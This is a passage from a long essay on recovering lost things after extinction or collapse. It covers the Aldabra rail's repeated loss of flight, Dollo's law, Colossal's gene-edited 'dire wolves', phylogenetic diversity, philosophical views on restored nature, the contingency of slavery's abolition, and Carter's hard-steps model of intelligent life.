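A person can value the tail without sharing the peahen's reasons for liking it. Logan James, who led the study of animal calls, told Scientific American that these signals were "never designed to attract humans" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Humans and Animals Often Like the Same Mating Calls*). But human admiration does not preserve the tail in the wild. If peahens lost their preference, natural selection would begin to shorten the tail, and a breeder who wanted to restore it permanently would have to restore the preference too.

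## The dire wolf, the Aldabra rail and the recovery of extinct kinds

A breeder trying to restore the peacock's tail could work with living peafowl, but someone trying to restore a whole extinct species has only its relatives and its remains. Something close to the return of an extinct animal has nevertheless happened without human help on Aldabra, a coral atoll in the Indian Ocean.

### A rail that lost flight twice

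Aldabra, in the Seychelles, has the last flightless bird in the Indian Ocean, a white-throated rail. Closely related rails that can fly live on Madagascar, about 400 kilometres away. Hume and Martill (2019), in *Repeated evolution of flightlessness in Dryolimnas rails*, compared fossils from two sites on the atoll. The older site held two wing bones, more than about 127,000 years old, that almost match those of today's flightless rail and differ considerably in size from those of the flying one. The sea then rose over the whole atoll and killed every land animal on it. The younger site, which probably dates from about 100,000 years ago, held part of a leg bone with the stoutness typical of flightless rails.

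Hume and Martill conclude that rails flew to Aldabra from Madagascar, lost the ability to fly, and died out with the atoll's other land life when the sea covered it, and that after the water fell, more rails arrived from Madagascar and also became flightless. The limestone from the flood formed between about 136,000 and 118,000 years ago, so if the dates are right, the second group lost flight within roughly 20,000 years.

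They call the evidence irrefutable, although part of one leg bone is little evidence. But the main conclusion hardly depends on the bone, which matters only for how quickly the rails changed. The rail on Aldabra today cannot fly, and if the flood covered everything, its ancestors must have arrived afterwards. If a few rails had survived on a dry islet, flight might have been lost only once.

The University of Kent's *New research into flightlessness in the Aldabra rail* (2020) explains why rails keep losing flight. Flight muscles use a lot of energy and bring little benefit on a small island without large predators. Rails also reach remote islands often, and the flying ancestor still lived on Madagascar, so new colonists could come from there. Giant tortoises returned to Aldabra too, because they float. The atoll's own horned crocodile, duck and petrel never returned, because they had no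 population elsewhere.

It is debatable whether the same bird returned. The two flightless populations shared a flying ancestor, but neither descended from the other. According to the Kent research, today's rail is a species of its own rather than a local form of the flying one. If the drowned population was equally distinct, one species died out and a very similar one later evolved in its place. That would satisfy someone who wants a flightless rail on Aldabra, but not someone who values the particular line of birds that was lost.

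### Dollo's law and its exceptions

A bird can lose flight just by having smaller versions of parts it already has. Regaining something complex should be harder, and in the 1890s the Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed that it never fully happens. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* (Forni, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in Dollo's version, an organism cannot return, even in part, to a state its ancestors had left behind. A lost part could still reappear in an altered form. Biologists now usually take Dollo's law to mean that complex parts do not reappear at all, and that version has many exceptions.

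The Eurasian lynx has a second lower molar that the ancestor of all cats had lost. Several groups of stick insects have wings, although their last common ancestor apparently had none. One group of frogs regained teeth in the lower jaw after about 200 million years without them.

Forni and colleagues explain such cases by the genes that survive the loss. Many genes do several jobs, so natural selection preserves them even when one job has ended. The frogs had never lost their upper teeth, and needed only to use the same genes in the lower jaw again. Experimenters can make chicken embryos start to grow teeth like a young alligator's, probably because birds still use the early steps of tooth growth to make feathers and scales. But the teeth lack enamel and dentine, because the genes for those have decayed. Jackman, Lynch and Gibert (2025), in *Challenging and redefining Dollo’s law of evolution*,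 add that some lost structures reappear only in animals that die before adulthood.

A gene that no longer has a function decays through random mutation. Suppose an unused gene has an even chance of being disabled every two million years. A single gene then has a 1 in 32 chance of lasting ten million years. But if a trait needs ten such genes, the chance that all ten survive just two million years is about 1 in 1,000. *The Gastric Phenotype in the Cypriniform Loaches* cites a calculation that a lost form is highly unlikely to return after more than ten million years. The frogs could regain teeth after a longer time because their tooth genes had never gone unused.

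Most of these exceptions are inferred from family trees. If a winged insect sits among wingless relatives, the simplest explanation may be that its lineage regained wings. But that inference can be wrong if the tree is missing species or has its branches in the wrong order. Some claimed reversals may therefore be mistakes, though newer methods still support the return of wings in stick insects.

All of these animals belonged to lineages that were still alive. A frog can carry the genes for a tooth that its ancestors lost, but an extinct species has no descendants to carry its genes. Some of its genes may survive in its relatives, and others survive for a while in its bones.

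### Twenty edits to a gray wolf

In April 2025 the Texas company Colossal Biosciences announced the first de-extinction, the deliberate return of an extinct species. The animal was the dire wolf, a large predator that vanished from North America about 13,000 years ago. The company's *Colossal Announces World's First De-Extinction* (2025) describes the method. Its scientists read the DNA in two fossils, a skull about 72,000 years old and a tooth about 13,000 years old, and compared it with that of living relatives. They took cells from the blood of a gray wolf and changed the DNA at 20 sites in 14 genes. Fifteen of the changes copied dire wolf variants. As Scientific American points out, no ancient DNA went into the cells; the scientists edited the gray wolf's own. They cloned the edited cells using donor eggs, and dogs carried the embryos. Two males, Romulus and Remus, were born in October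 2024, and a third pup, Khaleesi, in January 2025.

Some of the edits deliberately did not copy the dire wolf's DNA. That DNA suggested a pale coat, but changes to the three pigment genes involved can make gray wolves deaf or blind, so the team produced white fur by disabling two other genes. The pups' coats are therefore white for a different reason than the dire wolf's, if it was white. In Gizmodo's *Has the Dire Wolf Truly Been Resurrected?*, an expert objects that the genetic evidence for white fur is loose. For one gene that affects body size, the team used the version found in the largest gray wolves.

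In *On the ancestry and evolution of the extinct dire wolf*, a preprint largely by Colossal's scientists, Gedman, Pirovich and colleagues (2025) found about 14.6 million genetic differences between the dire wolf and a gray wolf. The fifteen copied variants are about one in a million of these. That fraction probably exaggerates how much is missing, since most of the differences may have no effect on the animal, but nobody knows which ones matter. The reconstructed genome also has gaps. About 17% of its sequence is blank, and it contains only 71% of the gray wolf's genes, mainly because the fossils yielded too little DNA in some regions.

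Living relatives are also of little help in recovering an extinct kind. Gedman and colleagues estimate that the dire wolf's line separated from those of living canids about 4.5 million years ago. About two-thirds of its ancestry came from a branch equally related to gray wolves, coyotes and dholes (Asian wild dogs), and the rest came from an older branch. Darwin doubted that breeders could remake a lost pigeon breed even from another species of pigeon.

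Independent specialists mostly rejected the company's claim. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, the leading international body on wild dogs and their relatives, concluded in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) that the three animals were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. A proxy is a stand-in that conservationists might release to fill an extinct animal's ecological role. The group saw no evidence that the pups looked like dire wolves rather than gray wolves, and it noted that prey such as mammoths and giant ground sloths are extinct. Philip Seddon, who chaired the working group behind the IUCN's guidelines on proxies, told the Science Media Centre that "for now extinction really is forever."

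Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, defended the name "dire wolf" by defining species by their appearance. Yet Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* quotes her calling the animals "grey wolves with 20 edits", while a company spokesperson insisted that Colossal had brought back the dire wolf. Coyne (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux “dire wolves”*, objects that under Shapiro's definition a breeder could make a dire wolf by selecting dogs for size and white fur. Size is an especially weak test because, according to Gedman and colleagues, dire wolves were only about as big as the largest living gray wolves.

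On 1 December 2026 the company announced two more pups, Baer and Ghost. They should grow to more than 130 pounds, about 30% heavier than a common gray wolf (Kluger, *Two New Dire Wolf Puppies Boost Colossal Biosciences' Quest*, 2026). The project is still far from a breeding population, according to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals* (2026). All five animals come from the cells of two male gray wolves. Khaleesi looks female but has male chromosomes and no working ovaries, so she cannot reproduce. The company would ideally use DNA from 50 wolves. It plans to keep the animals on reserves.

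The new pups serve as an experiment on epistasis, in which the effect of one genetic change depends on others. Epistasis also complicated the replays with bacteria. Shapiro wants to know whether the same edits have equally large effects in a different gray wolf. If they don't, a list of dire wolf variants will be a poor guide to building a dire wolf, because each variant evolved alongside millions of others that the pups lack.

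The two sides now agree on most of the facts, including the number of edits, but they disagree about whether a few resemblances justify calling the animals dire wolves. Whether the dire wolf has been recovered depends less on the name than on what people hoped to get back. If they wanted to see a large white wolf, the project has succeeded, but it has restored very little of the dire wolf's biology, and nobody has tried to restore the way it lived.

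### What a genome leaves out

Even a complete genome would not contain everything that made dire wolves what they were. Down To Earth's *Dire wolves reborn?* cites a scientist who lists epigenetic differences, which affect how active genes are without changing their sequence, among the things nobody yet understands about the species. OTS's *Genome Sequencing and Gene Editing Ancient DNA in a Living Species* (2025) cites the palaeobiologist David Gold, who says the pups will probably behave differently from real dire wolves because no dire wolf pack is raising them.

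Geo News' *Colossal's dire wolves are now living as pack for first time* reports that the three wolves did not kill the first rabbit they caught, but have since learned to kill small prey and have begun to chase deer. They seem to have worked this out for themselves, so some of what looks like lost knowledge may return through practice. But nobody can say whether they hunt as dire wolves did, because fossils and DNA do not record how a pack brought down a bison.

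Recovery of a lost tradition is easier to test in birdsong. Young male zebra finches learn their song from adults, and males who grow up without a tutor sing a crude version. In 2009 the biologist Olga Fehér and her colleagues let such males tutor young birds, then used those birds as tutors for the next generation. Each generation altered the song it copied, and within three or four generations the songs had come close to those of wild finches. The birds evidently inherit a bias towards a certain kind of song, which can restore the tradition from a crude version.

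The bias does not restore any particular song. The regent honeyeater, an Australian bird, has become so rare that many young males cannot find an adult of their own species to copy. Ross Crates and his colleagues reported in 2021 that about one wild male in eight sang only the songs of other species. So a tradition can disappear while the species is still alive. If the honeyeater died out and someone cloned it from frozen cells, the chicks could learn its song from recordings, but there are no recordings of the dire wolf's howl.

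### Phylogenetic diversity and the time it takes to regain

Another species may also take a lost one's place. *Lost, gained, and regained functional and phylogenetic diversity of European mammals* cites proposals to restore grazing or predation with living species similar to the extinct ones. Such a substitute can keep a grassland open, but it does not replace the lost evolutionary history. Conservation biologists measure that history as phylogenetic diversity, the total length of the branches connecting a set of species on their family tree, usually in millions of years.

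In a hypothetical group of four species, A, B, C and D, D's line split from the others 30 million years ago. C's line split from the ancestor of A and B 10 million years ago, and A and B split from each other 2 million years ago.

| Branch | Length (million years) |
|---|---|
| A alone | 2 |
| B alone | 2 |
| Shared by A and B | 8 |
| C alone | 10 |
| Shared by A, B and C | 20 |
| D alone | 30 |
| Total | 72 |

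If A dies out, the tree loses only 2 million years, because B still carries the history they shared. If both die out, it loses 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 million years. If only D dies out, it loses 30 million.

To estimate future losses, biologists multiply the length of each branch of the evolutionary tree by the chance that every species descended from it will die out, then add the results. *Threat Diversity Will Erode Mammalian Phylogenetic Diversity in the Near Future* applies this method to mammals. Suppose species A and B each have a branch of 2 million years, share an earlier branch of 8 million, and each have an even chance of extinction. If their fates are independent, the chance of losing both is a quarter, and the expected loss is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 million years. If one disease threatens both, so that they survive or die together, the expected loss rises to half of 12, or 6 million years. The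 shared branch is therefore more likely to survive when different things threaten the two species.

The total can grow again, because each living species adds a year of branch length every year. After D's extinction, A, B and C together would add 3 million years of branch length every million years. The tree would regain its old total of 72 million years in 10 million years, or sooner if the three species split into new ones, but none of the added length would belong to D's line.

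In 2018 Matt Davis, Søren Faurby and Jens-Christian Svenning estimated how long mammals would need for this kind of recovery. More than 300 mammal species have died out since the Late Pleistocene, the period of the last ice ages, and more than 2.5 billion years of unique evolutionary history disappeared with them. They simulated future evolution on the hopeful assumption that extinctions would fall to their natural rate within 50 years. Even then, mammals would need 3 to 5 million years to regain the diversity they are likely to lose in those 50 years, and 5 to 7 million years to regain the diversity they had before modern humans, who appeared about 300,000 years ago.

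On islands, recovery also depends on who can get there. *The macroevolutionary impact of recent and imminent mammal extinctions on Madagascar* estimates how long the island would need to regain the number of mammal species it had before people arrived:

| Starting point | Bats | Other land mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Today's species | 1.6 million years | 2.9 million years |
| After threatened species die out | 2.9 million years | 23 million years |

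Madagascar's native mammals descend from 33 colonisations, 28 of them by bats. Lemurs and the island's other flightless mammals descend from only five, so if they were lost, most of their diversity would have to evolve again from whatever survived there. Aldabra regained a flightless rail because flying rails could colonise the atoll again, as bats could Madagascar.

These recovery times are for total branch length, so a tree that lost its only elephant could regain 30 million years of branch length entirely in new mice. Branch length also doesn't measure how well animals live or how beautiful they are. It is more useful as a rough guide to what could come back, because a species on a long branch of its own has no close relative from which anything like it could evolve again or be rebuilt. The Aldabra rail's branch is probably short, since its line separated from the flying rail's only recently,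 whereas the dire wolf's line had been separate for millions of years.

### Would a perfect copy restore the value?

Suppose that a future company could synthesize the dire wolf's whole genome, recover its way of life and raise a healthy pack on land with suitable prey, and that no biologist could tell the new animals from the old. The American philosopher Holmes Rolston would still have doubted that the species had returned. From the 1980s he argued that a species is a historical lineage, a form of life that each generation passes on to the next, and that extinction is therefore a kind of "superkilling", which destroys the form as well as the animals. He also thought that the place where a species lives partly makes it what it is. On this view the company would have founded a new line of animals that resembled an old one.

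Lineages can survive interruptions, however. Lenski's bacteria spent years frozen and then resumed evolving in a fresh flask, and nobody thinks of them as copies. In 2003 Spanish researchers cloned the last bucardo, a wild goat of the Pyrenees, from cells they had frozen before she died in 2000. The kid died within minutes because of a lung defect, but if she had lived, it would be natural to call her a bucardo. The perfect dire wolf would be made from information about the extinct animals' DNA, without any of their surviving cells. Someone who accepts the cloned bucardo but rejects the perfect dire wolf has to explain why a thawed cell can continue a lineage when an exact transcript of its DNA cannot.

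A more basic objection is that lineages don't feel anything. If only sentient beings can fare well or badly, a break in the lineage harms nobody, and a cub in the new pack would enjoy playing as much as an ice age cub did. Rolston replied that a species has a good of its own, since it maintains a form of life over thousands of generations. Critics answer that the form persists because individual animals reproduce, and that the species itself can't be better or worse off.

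In his 1982 essay "Faking Nature", the Australian philosopher Robert Elliot considered a mining company that wants to dig up a stretch of wild dunes and promises to restore them exactly afterwards. He compared the restored dunes to a forged painting. People value a Vermeer partly because Vermeer painted it, and even a flawless copy lacks that origin. Elliot thought people also value wild places partly because natural processes made them without human design. He accepted that a restored landscape is better than a ruined one, but denied that it makes up for everything the mining destroyed.

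Elliot's comparison with forgery does not depend on deceit, so a company could not answer it just by openly labeling its wolves as copies. He imagined someone who admires a delicate carving until they learn that its maker killed a person for the bone. The carving looks the same, but its history changes what it is worth to them. This shows that origins can matter, but the example works because of a murder. Bringing an animal back is more like repairing damage, especially if people helped to cause its extinction, and people don't usually think less of a thing because someone repaired it.

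The comparison with painting also assumes that a species can be forged. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that a symphony cannot be forged in the way a painting can, because an orchestra that plays every note correctly has performed the real symphony, whoever copied out the score. A perfect copy of a dire wolf would be a real dire wolf if a species is like a symphony and its genome like the score, but not if a species is like a painting. Biologists who treat species as branches of a family tree favour the comparison with painting, since two branches remain separate however alike they look. But they classify species this way to trace ancestry, which does not establish that ancestry is what makes an animal worth having.

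The Aldabra rail shows how the two philosophers' concerns differ. Elliot would not object to the second flightless rail, because nobody designed it. For Rolston, the flood still ended a lineage, even though nature soon produced another very like it. Elliot would object to the perfect dire wolf, and Rolston probably would too.

Both arguments imply that s, the share of the lost worth that a replacement makes up in the earlier formula, is less than one even for a perfect copy, though neither implies that a copy would be worthless. The shortfall depends on how much of the animal's worth lay in its history. Origin makes no difference to the welfare of the pack, but it may be most of what matters to a visitor who wants to stand near something that has survived since the ice age.

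### When recovery works

Both natural and deliberate recovery need surviving relatives. The rail's relatives supplied new colonists. A cloned animal's relatives supply the egg, the womb and the milk, and may also have to teach it how to live. More distant relatives do these jobs less well. The scientists who cloned the bucardo had intact cells, eggs from domestic goats, and Spanish ibex and ibex-goat hybrids to carry the embryos. The kid did not survive, even though this was far better material than anyone has for the dire wolf.

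Deliberate recovery also needs sufficient records, and those deteriorate. The oldest DNA scientists have read is about two million years old, so no improvement in gene editing will bring back a dinosaur from its bones. Records of behaviour exist only if someone made them while the animals were alive.

Finally, the value must not depend on origin. A good enough copy could satisfy someone who wants deer to be hunted or cubs to play, but not someone who wants the original lineage, unless living cells or seeds have kept that lineage going.

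These conditions affect what to protect first. As long as flying rails survive on Madagascar, a flightless rail could evolve on Aldabra a third time if the present one went extinct. If the flying rails died out, that possibility would be lost, even if no bird on the atoll had been harmed.

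## The abolition of slavery and the return of moral values after a collapse

People pass on moral values by teaching, example and law, so a society can lose them while its members survive, much as regent honeyeaters are losing their song. A value might also never spread. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that slavery could easily never have been abolished. It is now illegal in every country, but MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a society with today's technology might have only about a 50/50 chance of having banned it, or even lower.

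### How the British campaign began

MacAskill relies heavily on *Moral Capital* (2006), a history of British abolitionism by Christopher Leslie Brown of Columbia University. Brown thinks some people recognized that slavery was wrong long before there was a movement to abolish it. He told 80,000 Hours that medieval lawyers already regarded it as contrary to natural law, but that earlier opponents had narrower aims than ending it everywhere. In the 1500s, for example, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish crown's right to enslave Native Americans, and Islamic revival movements in West Africa tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders.

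The Quakers, a Christian group with no priesthood that could silence dissenters, were the first community to question slaveholding consistently. From the 1680s some of them argued that owning people conflicted with their pacifism and their commitment to simple living. In Pennsylvania and nearby colonies, slaves usually made up 5% to 10% of the population and did the same work as poor white people, so Quakers could attack slavery without overturning their whole society. In Barbados, where the sugar plantations depended on slaves, Quaker dissent soon died out. By the 1770s Quakers in America were expelling members who kept slaves, though at first mainly to settle what it meant to be a Quaker.

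The quarrel that led to the American Revolution gave opponents of slavery a wider audience. Colonists who objected to British taxes claimed natural rights, and the Quaker campaigner Anthony Benezet asked why enslaved Africans did not have the same rights. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists blamed British slave ships. Neither side meant to free anyone, but both now treated slavery as somebody's fault, and opposing it became a sign of virtue. In 1787 a small group in London, including Thomas Clarkson, founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery itself, in most of the empire, in 1833.

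Brown considers the start of this movement the unlikely part. Once it existed, campaigners could keep trying until politics favoured them. Both victories followed political changes that had little to do with slavery. A campaign with a 5% chance of success each year would have about a 92% chance of succeeding within 50 years.

Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Brown stresses how unusual the historical moment was, whereas MacAskill stresses the choices activists made. If the moment mattered more than those choices, a new Clarkson would achieve little without something like a new American Revolution. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. He told 80,000 Hours that abolition had been very unlikely, but in this later discussion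 he claims only that it was not inevitable.

Other countries might show how often abolition happens independently. The Dutch had arguably the first modern economy, yet their antislavery petitions attracted almost no signatures. Brown overstates Britain's role in saying that no country abolished slavery without its example or pressure, because France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after enslaved people in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) had risen and freed themselves. Napoleon restored it eight years later. In AD 9 the Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves, but he dropped the ban within a few years. People have evidently thought of abolition more than once, but have seldom made it last. After 1815 Britain pressed other countries to end their slave trades. Unlike the bacteria in Lenski's twelve flasks, these countries were not isolated from one another, so nobody can know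 what they would have done alone.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and British industry no longer needed them. If he was right, societies that industrialized again would probably abolish slavery again. But Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still thriving when Britain banned the slave trade, and most historians now agree. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who had abandoned slavery because it was no longer profitable.

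Brown gives a good reason to doubt that economic growth guarantees abolition by making forced labour inefficient. Slaves filled many government posts in the Roman Empire, and owners have also used slaves as soldiers, as household servants, for sex and as luxuries. Slavery could therefore survive in an economy of machines and office work that had no need of slaves in the fields. But slaveholders whose profits were falling would presumably have had less money and influence to resist abolition.

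If Brown had to defend a structural explanation, he would point to the spread of political power. As more people entered politics, many of the newcomers were too poor to own slaves and resented those who could. But the United States gave the vote to nearly all white men in the early 1800s, while slavery was expanding there.

MacAskill acknowledges another rival view, that abolition was part of a broad trend towards liberalism and so would be likely wherever that trend occurred. But he doubts that a society has to become liberal to develop modern technology. He guesses that China or some other country would have developed it without Western liberalism, perhaps a little later, and that that country's culture might have been very different.

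### Souls equal before God

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in If Anyone Builds It that concern for all people depended on a particular religious belief. Christians held that God had made every human being, which gave them all equal standing in the eyes of Heaven. This belief may also have helped Christianity spread, because Christians who cared about distant souls sent missionaries to convert them, by persuasion or force. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that people could have come to care about everyone without this belief, but they doubt it happened that way. They add that hardly any society has yet tested whether such concern lasts a century or two after people stop believing in a religion that teaches it.

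The Quakers are evidence for this view, since they believed that every person has access to an inner light from God. But this belief was clearly not enough to turn them against slavery, because they held it for decades while owning slaves. Brown points out that Christians created slavery in the Americas and that theologians defended slavery for a millennium and a half. He says only that Christianity may have made antislavery more likely in the very long run.

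Universal concern also doesn't seem to require Christianity. As MacAskill told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Will MacAskill*, the Mohists of ancient China argued for an impartial morality and helped besieged cities defend themselves. The Mohists did appeal to a Heaven that cares for everyone, so another religion may have played the same role. But Buddhists taught compassion for all sentient beings while denying that anyone has a permanent soul.

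None of these older traditions produced a lasting movement to end slavery. Different societies may therefore be fairly likely to arrive at the principle of universal concern independently, but large-scale action on it is much rarer. Brown thinks it is normal for people to hold a value without acting on it. He compares slavery with eating meat, which he does although he considers it indefensible.

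### Average draws and lucky draws

MacAskill thinks that if a war or pandemic killed nine-tenths of humanity, the survivors' descendants would recover modern technology more reliably than moral values, because technology benefits whoever has it. If only one society among thousands has a growing economy, that society will eventually account for nearly all of the world's production. Freeing its slaves does not guarantee that a society will outgrow the others.

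If we have no reason to think history went unusually well or badly, we can be optimistic about the values of the rebuilt civilisation. A rerun from 1000 BC would be about as likely to produce better values than ours as worse ones, and the survivors would start with much of the moral progress that people have made since then. Their descendants should therefore do better on average than people have done so far.

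A pessimist replies that humanity has been lucky. Most past societies had much worse values by modern standards, and a fascist or communist empire might have dominated the twentieth century. If present values are among the best tenth of those history could have produced, nine in ten reruns of history would end with worse values.

MacAskill told Patel that people should start by assuming their values are average, but he concluded that ours are better than that. He listed abolition, feminism, liberalism and democracy as gains that might not have happened. These gains may not be independent, since Brown thinks the campaign against slavery made a women's rights movement far more likely. As a counterexample, MacAskill said that most of the world's vegetarians live in India, and that if the Industrial Revolution had begun there, factory farming might not exist on a large scale.

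We can't easily tell whether we have been lucky in our values, because we judge them by those same values. MacAskill remarks that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would congratulate themselves on the moral progress that followed. A civilisation will therefore tend to think itself lucky whether or not it has been. If reflection can discover moral truths, people might eventually find out how well their history had gone. MacAskill hopes for this, but he considers good argument a weak influence on what people come to believe. On Street's view, there would be no independent standard for comparing one possible history with another.

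### What survivors would inherit

A civilisation that recovered from a collapse would inherit some of its values from the one before. Suppose values could be scored, with the average history scoring 50 and ours 70, and let r be the share of that 20-point lead that survives the collapse. Leaving aside any further progress, the expected score after recovery is 50 + 20r, which is 68 if r is 0.9 but only 54 if r is 0.2. If our score is 50, there is no lead to preserve. So the luckier humanity has been in its values, the more it matters how much of them survives.

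If nine in ten people died, about 800 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 1750, and probably a great many books would too. The books would preserve the arguments against slavery, but if Brown is right, people were never short of arguments. The idea of natural rights was available for centuries before anyone built a mass campaign against slavery on it, and libraries also contain Aristotle's defence of slavery. The historical record might be more useful, because survivors would know that every country had once abolished slavery and that modern economies had managed without it, which nobody could have told Parliament in 1787.

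Surviving institutions could matter more, because a collapse might make forced labour more profitable. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued that landowners gain most from forced labour when land is plentiful and workers are scarce, since free workers can demand high wages or leave to farm for themselves. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. Serfdom then declined in western Europe, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe imposed it more harshly. Historians disagree about why, but one explanation is that western peasants had stronger village communities, which helped them resist. If so, whether a shortage of workers leads to freedom or bondage can depend on how well the workers are organised.

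The outcome would also depend on which groups survived, as with Darwin's pigeons. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a nuclear war could destroy most of the world's liberal democracies, and he guessed that liberal democracy would have about an even chance of predominating after a recovery.

Even a value that was sure to return could be absent for a long time. The formula for expected loss counts only permanent loss. If slavery came back for five centuries and people then abolished it again, the formula would give a loss of zero, although millions would have lived and died as slaves.

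### Do richer societies come to share the same values?

If prosperity itself changes values, a rebuilt civilisation might end up with values like ours regardless of those it inherited. In the 1970s, the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up fearing hunger or violence prioritise order and survival, whereas people who grow up secure care more about freedom and self-expression.

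In surveys from around 1970, people in six western European countries chose two goals from a list of four: keeping order, fighting rising prices, protecting free speech and giving people more say in government. About four times as many people chose order and prices as chose free speech and a greater say. The ratio was more than ten to one among the oldest people and about one to one among the youngest adults. Younger generations replaced older ones, and by about 2000 the ratio was roughly one to one in the whole population.

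Christian Welzel, who worked with Inglehart, uses 12 questions from the World Values Survey to measure what he calls emancipative values. They cover four topics:

- whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience
- whether women should have the same claim as men to education, jobs and political leadership
- whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified
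- whether people should have free speech and more say in their government, jobs and communities

Welzel converts the answers into a score from 0 to 1. Scores tend to be higher in richer and better-educated societies, and among younger generations in most parts of the world. This is evidence against the idea that moral change is a random walk.

But societies can move in the same direction without reaching the same place. In 2021 Welzel reported that a country's cultural zone, a group of countries with a shared history, accounts for about 70% of the variation between countries in how democratic or autocratic they are, and that this share had hardly changed in 120 years. In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared surveys taken in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had diverged, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression. Rich Western countries had moved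 away from much of the rest of the world.

The countries in these surveys are not independent cases either. Those that became rich recently did so when many of the most powerful states were already liberal, and may have copied them. MacAskill thinks that much apparent convergence comes from one powerful culture exporting its habits, as Europeans did with monogamy. A civilisation rebuilding after a collapse might have no liberal states to copy except those described in books.

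Brown had not seen this research when 80,000 Hours described it to him, and he gave the argument no weight. He pointed out that the wealthiest European nations of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery, and that Rome was rich and held slaves on a vast scale. These examples are weaker evidence against Inglehart's theory than he suggests, because the theory is about whether ordinary people grow up secure, and most Romans and eighteenth-century Europeans did not. For the same reason, though, the theory can't explain British abolition, which came before mass prosperity. At most, prosperity might have led to abolition later by another route.

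Welzel's questions are also limited to personal freedom, sexual equality and political voice, and none is about slavery. The surveys began in 1981, the year Mauritania became the last country to abolish slavery, so they could not have recorded how growing wealth affects support for legal slavery. The index does not measure concern for foreigners, future generations or animals either.

Wealth has so far mostly had the opposite effect on the treatment of animals, because people generally eat more meat as their countries become richer. Indians still eat very little meat for their income, and MacAskill traces India's vegetarianism to religious teachings thousands of years old. A rebuilt civilisation might therefore come to accept divorce simply by growing rich, while its treatment of animals might depend on which religions had survived.

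## Another intelligent species in humanity's place

Most collapses would leave some people to rebuild. If nobody survived, law, science and deliberate conservation would not return unless another species built a civilisation. Darwin speculated that reptiles might eventually become more intellectual than mammals, but he could not tell whether the Earth would last long enough. Scientists can now estimate how much time is left, but they cannot estimate how long a new civilisation would take to develop.

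### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that, by his round figures, humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all. He assumed that the speed of evolution has nothing to do with the lifetime of a star, so he saw no reason why the two figures should be so close.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) retraces Carter's argument that beings like humans are rare. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars age, humans should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. It would be an odd coincidence if the usual time matched the Sun's lifetime. Carter therefore preferred the possibility that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On most planets it then never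 evolves, and on the few exceptions it tends to evolve late. Observers can only live on the exceptions, so they should expect much of their star's life to have passed.

He proposed that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, which are changes that intelligent life requires and that take a long time on average compared with the time available. Easy steps happen soon enough to leave out of the calculation.

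Suppose a planet is habitable for a period T, and n hard steps have to happen in order. If the first step has a small, constant chance a₁ of happening each year, the chance that it has happened by time t is about a₁t. For all n steps, the chance is about

a₁a₂…aₙtⁿ/n!

The chance of success by time t therefore grows as tⁿ, where n is the number of hard steps. Doubling the time doubles the chance if there is one hard step and multiplies it by 32 if there are five. Of the planets that succeed within the available time T, a share (t/T)ⁿ have done so by time t. The average time of success is nT/(n + 1), which leaves an average of T/(n + 1) afterwards. The steps also tend to be evenly spaced, about T/(n + 1) apart.

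The individual chances a₁, a₂ and so on have cancelled out, so a step that would normally take 20 billion years and one that would normally take 20 trillion take about the same time, on average, on planets where both happened in time. Roughly 600 million years separate the first animals from humans, but if the last step was hard, we can't use that figure to estimate how long it would take a second time.

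Carter thought there were at most two hard steps, because with more, humans should have appeared nearer the end of the Sun's life. Later researchers pointed out that the Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun burns out, so they proposed more steps. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts. According to Mills and colleagues, the average gap is about 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

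### Were the steps really hard?

Mills and colleagues doubt that any of the five was hard. The main reason to think otherwise is that each seems to have happened only once, but they offer three other explanations for that.

An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have happened more often, because evidence disappears. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

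Another explanation is that the first lineage to make a change leaves no opportunity for others to make it. Our ancestors may have helped drive the Neanderthals and other human relatives to extinction, which would have left only one species with human-like intelligence. Finally, a successful lineage can destroy the conditions that produced it. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen, but living things later added oxygen, which would now prevent life from starting again in the same way.

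These explanations have different implications for recovery. If humans are unique only because they keep rivals out, their extinction would give other clever animals an opportunity. If a lineage has destroyed the conditions it came from, its extinction would not immediately restore them. For example, if all life died, the oxygen it had produced would remain for a time, slowly reacting with rocks and volcanic gases.

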